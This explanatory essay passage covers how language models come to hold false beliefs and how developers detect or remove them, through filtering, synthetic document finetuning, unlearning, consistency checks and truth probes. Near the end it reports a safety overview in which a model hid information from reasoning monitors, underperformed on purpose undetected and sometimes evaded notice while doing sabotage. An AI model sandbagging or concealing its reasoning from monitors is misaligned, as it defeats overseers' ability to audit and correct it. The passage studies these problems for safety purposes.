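Developers can also filter out false texts before training. In the Great Wall of China example, seven in ten texts contained the false claim that astronauts could see the wall from the Moon. If a filter removes half of the false texts, 35 remain for every 30 true ones, and the model that fits the remaining texts best gives the false claim a probability of 0.54. The model's most probable answer becomes true only if the filter removes more than 57 per cent of the false texts.

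If 40,000 documents repeat a false claim and a filter catches nine in ten, 4,000 remain, which may still be enough for a model like Llama to learn it. The filter also needs some way of recognising the falsehood. If developers filter with a language model that holds the same false belief, it may remove the true texts instead. If they remove every text that mentions the claim, they also lose those that refute it.

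Once a model has learned a falsehood, developers can train it on documents that state the truth. The experiments with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) show that this can change a belief, since the same method replaced true beliefs with false ones. They also suggest that varied texts that assume cakes bake at 350 °F, such as recipes, oven manuals and bakery accounts, would work better than repeated statements that cakes don't bake at 450 °F.

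Whether the false conclusions disappear too depends on how the model stores them, as it did with Abe and Bob. A model that works out an oven's life from the baking temperature will give a better estimate once it has the right temperature. If the false documents also taught it that bakery ovens last eight years, it may keep that figure. Researchers who used truth probes to look for such changes after SDF got mixed results. Direct edits to the parameters spread even less reliably to a claim's consequences.

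*Unlearning* means trying to remove something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A simple method is to reverse ordinary training, changing the parameters so that the unwanted text becomes less probable. This does not teach the model what is true, so if "450 °F" becomes less likely, "425 °F" may take its place. The loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the unwanted text, also grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the reversed training has no natural stopping point and can damage other abilities.

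Berdoz and colleagues use the same operation to trace data. They adjust a model to make one of its outputs less probable, and separately to make that output more probable, then measure how the loss on each training text changes. They take the texts whose loss changes most as the likely sources. The method can work only because changing the probability of one text affects others. Unlearning a claim might therefore weaken the model's belief in some of its consequences, but also in true claims that it learned from similar text.

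Deliberate unlearning may leave traces that direct questions miss, as ordinary forgetting does. A good test would therefore include tasks that depend on the false belief without mentioning it, and would check whether a little more training brings the belief back.

### Noticing an error nobody suspects

All of these methods require someone to identify the false belief first. Developers can look for unknown errors by asking a model related questions and checking whether its answers conflict. This works best for claims that contradict a lot of what the model knows. For example, a model might believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law and also that the Earth's orbit is stable, but an inverse cube law would make the orbit unstable. A false belief about the result of the 2022 vote in Kansas contradicts much less, so it is harder to find this way. The method can also miss the robot's false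 belief if the robot decides that chronicles usually report saints' deaths wrongly, because its beliefs can then be perfectly consistent.

Finding a conflict between beliefs doesn't show which one is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation called *consolidation*, which makes a belief base consistent by removing some of its more dispensable beliefs. If the true belief is the more dispensable one, the system becomes consistent but keeps the false belief.

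Comparing a model with another source can reveal errors that are consistent within the model, if the source can be right where the model is wrong. Suppose two models each get 10 per cent of a set of facts wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on only 1 per cent of the facts, so comparing their answers exposes at least nine tenths of each model's errors. If they learned half of their errors from the same web pages, the comparison will miss at least half. Checking a model against measurements is safer, because baking a cake or opening a tomb gives evidence that doesn't depend on what earlier writers believed.

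When a model's answer disagrees with its search results, a developer can treat the disagreement as a reason to investigate. If the model resolves the disagreement itself, its new answer may only reflect the most recent text in its input, as when Llama changed its answer to match staged search results.

Even a truth probe that perfectly detected what a model believes would label the model's false beliefs as true. It would help catch a model that lies, but not one that is mistaken. Even probes trained on known implanted falsehoods missed some other implanted falsehoods.

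The reasoning that many models write before they answer can be more useful, because it may include the false premise. If a model's estimate of a bakery's budget includes the line "ovens run at 450 °F, so they wear out sooner", anyone who bakes can spot the mistake. They could then correct the temperature and ask for a new estimate to see whether the conclusion depended on that premise.

This method may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes escaped notice when asked to carry out sabotage.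 OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and reports that it breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't rely on written reasoning.

Those tests were mostly about deliberate concealment, and a model that sincerely believes a falsehood has no reason to hide it. It may still not state the belief, because people and models seldom write down what they take for granted. The robot would not explain that saints cannot die, just as it would not explain that 1220 comes after 1170. A developer could ask a model to list every assumption behind an important answer and check each one against independent evidence. That would be a rough substitute for Doyle's justifications, although the model might list plausible assumptions it never used and omit the false one it did use.
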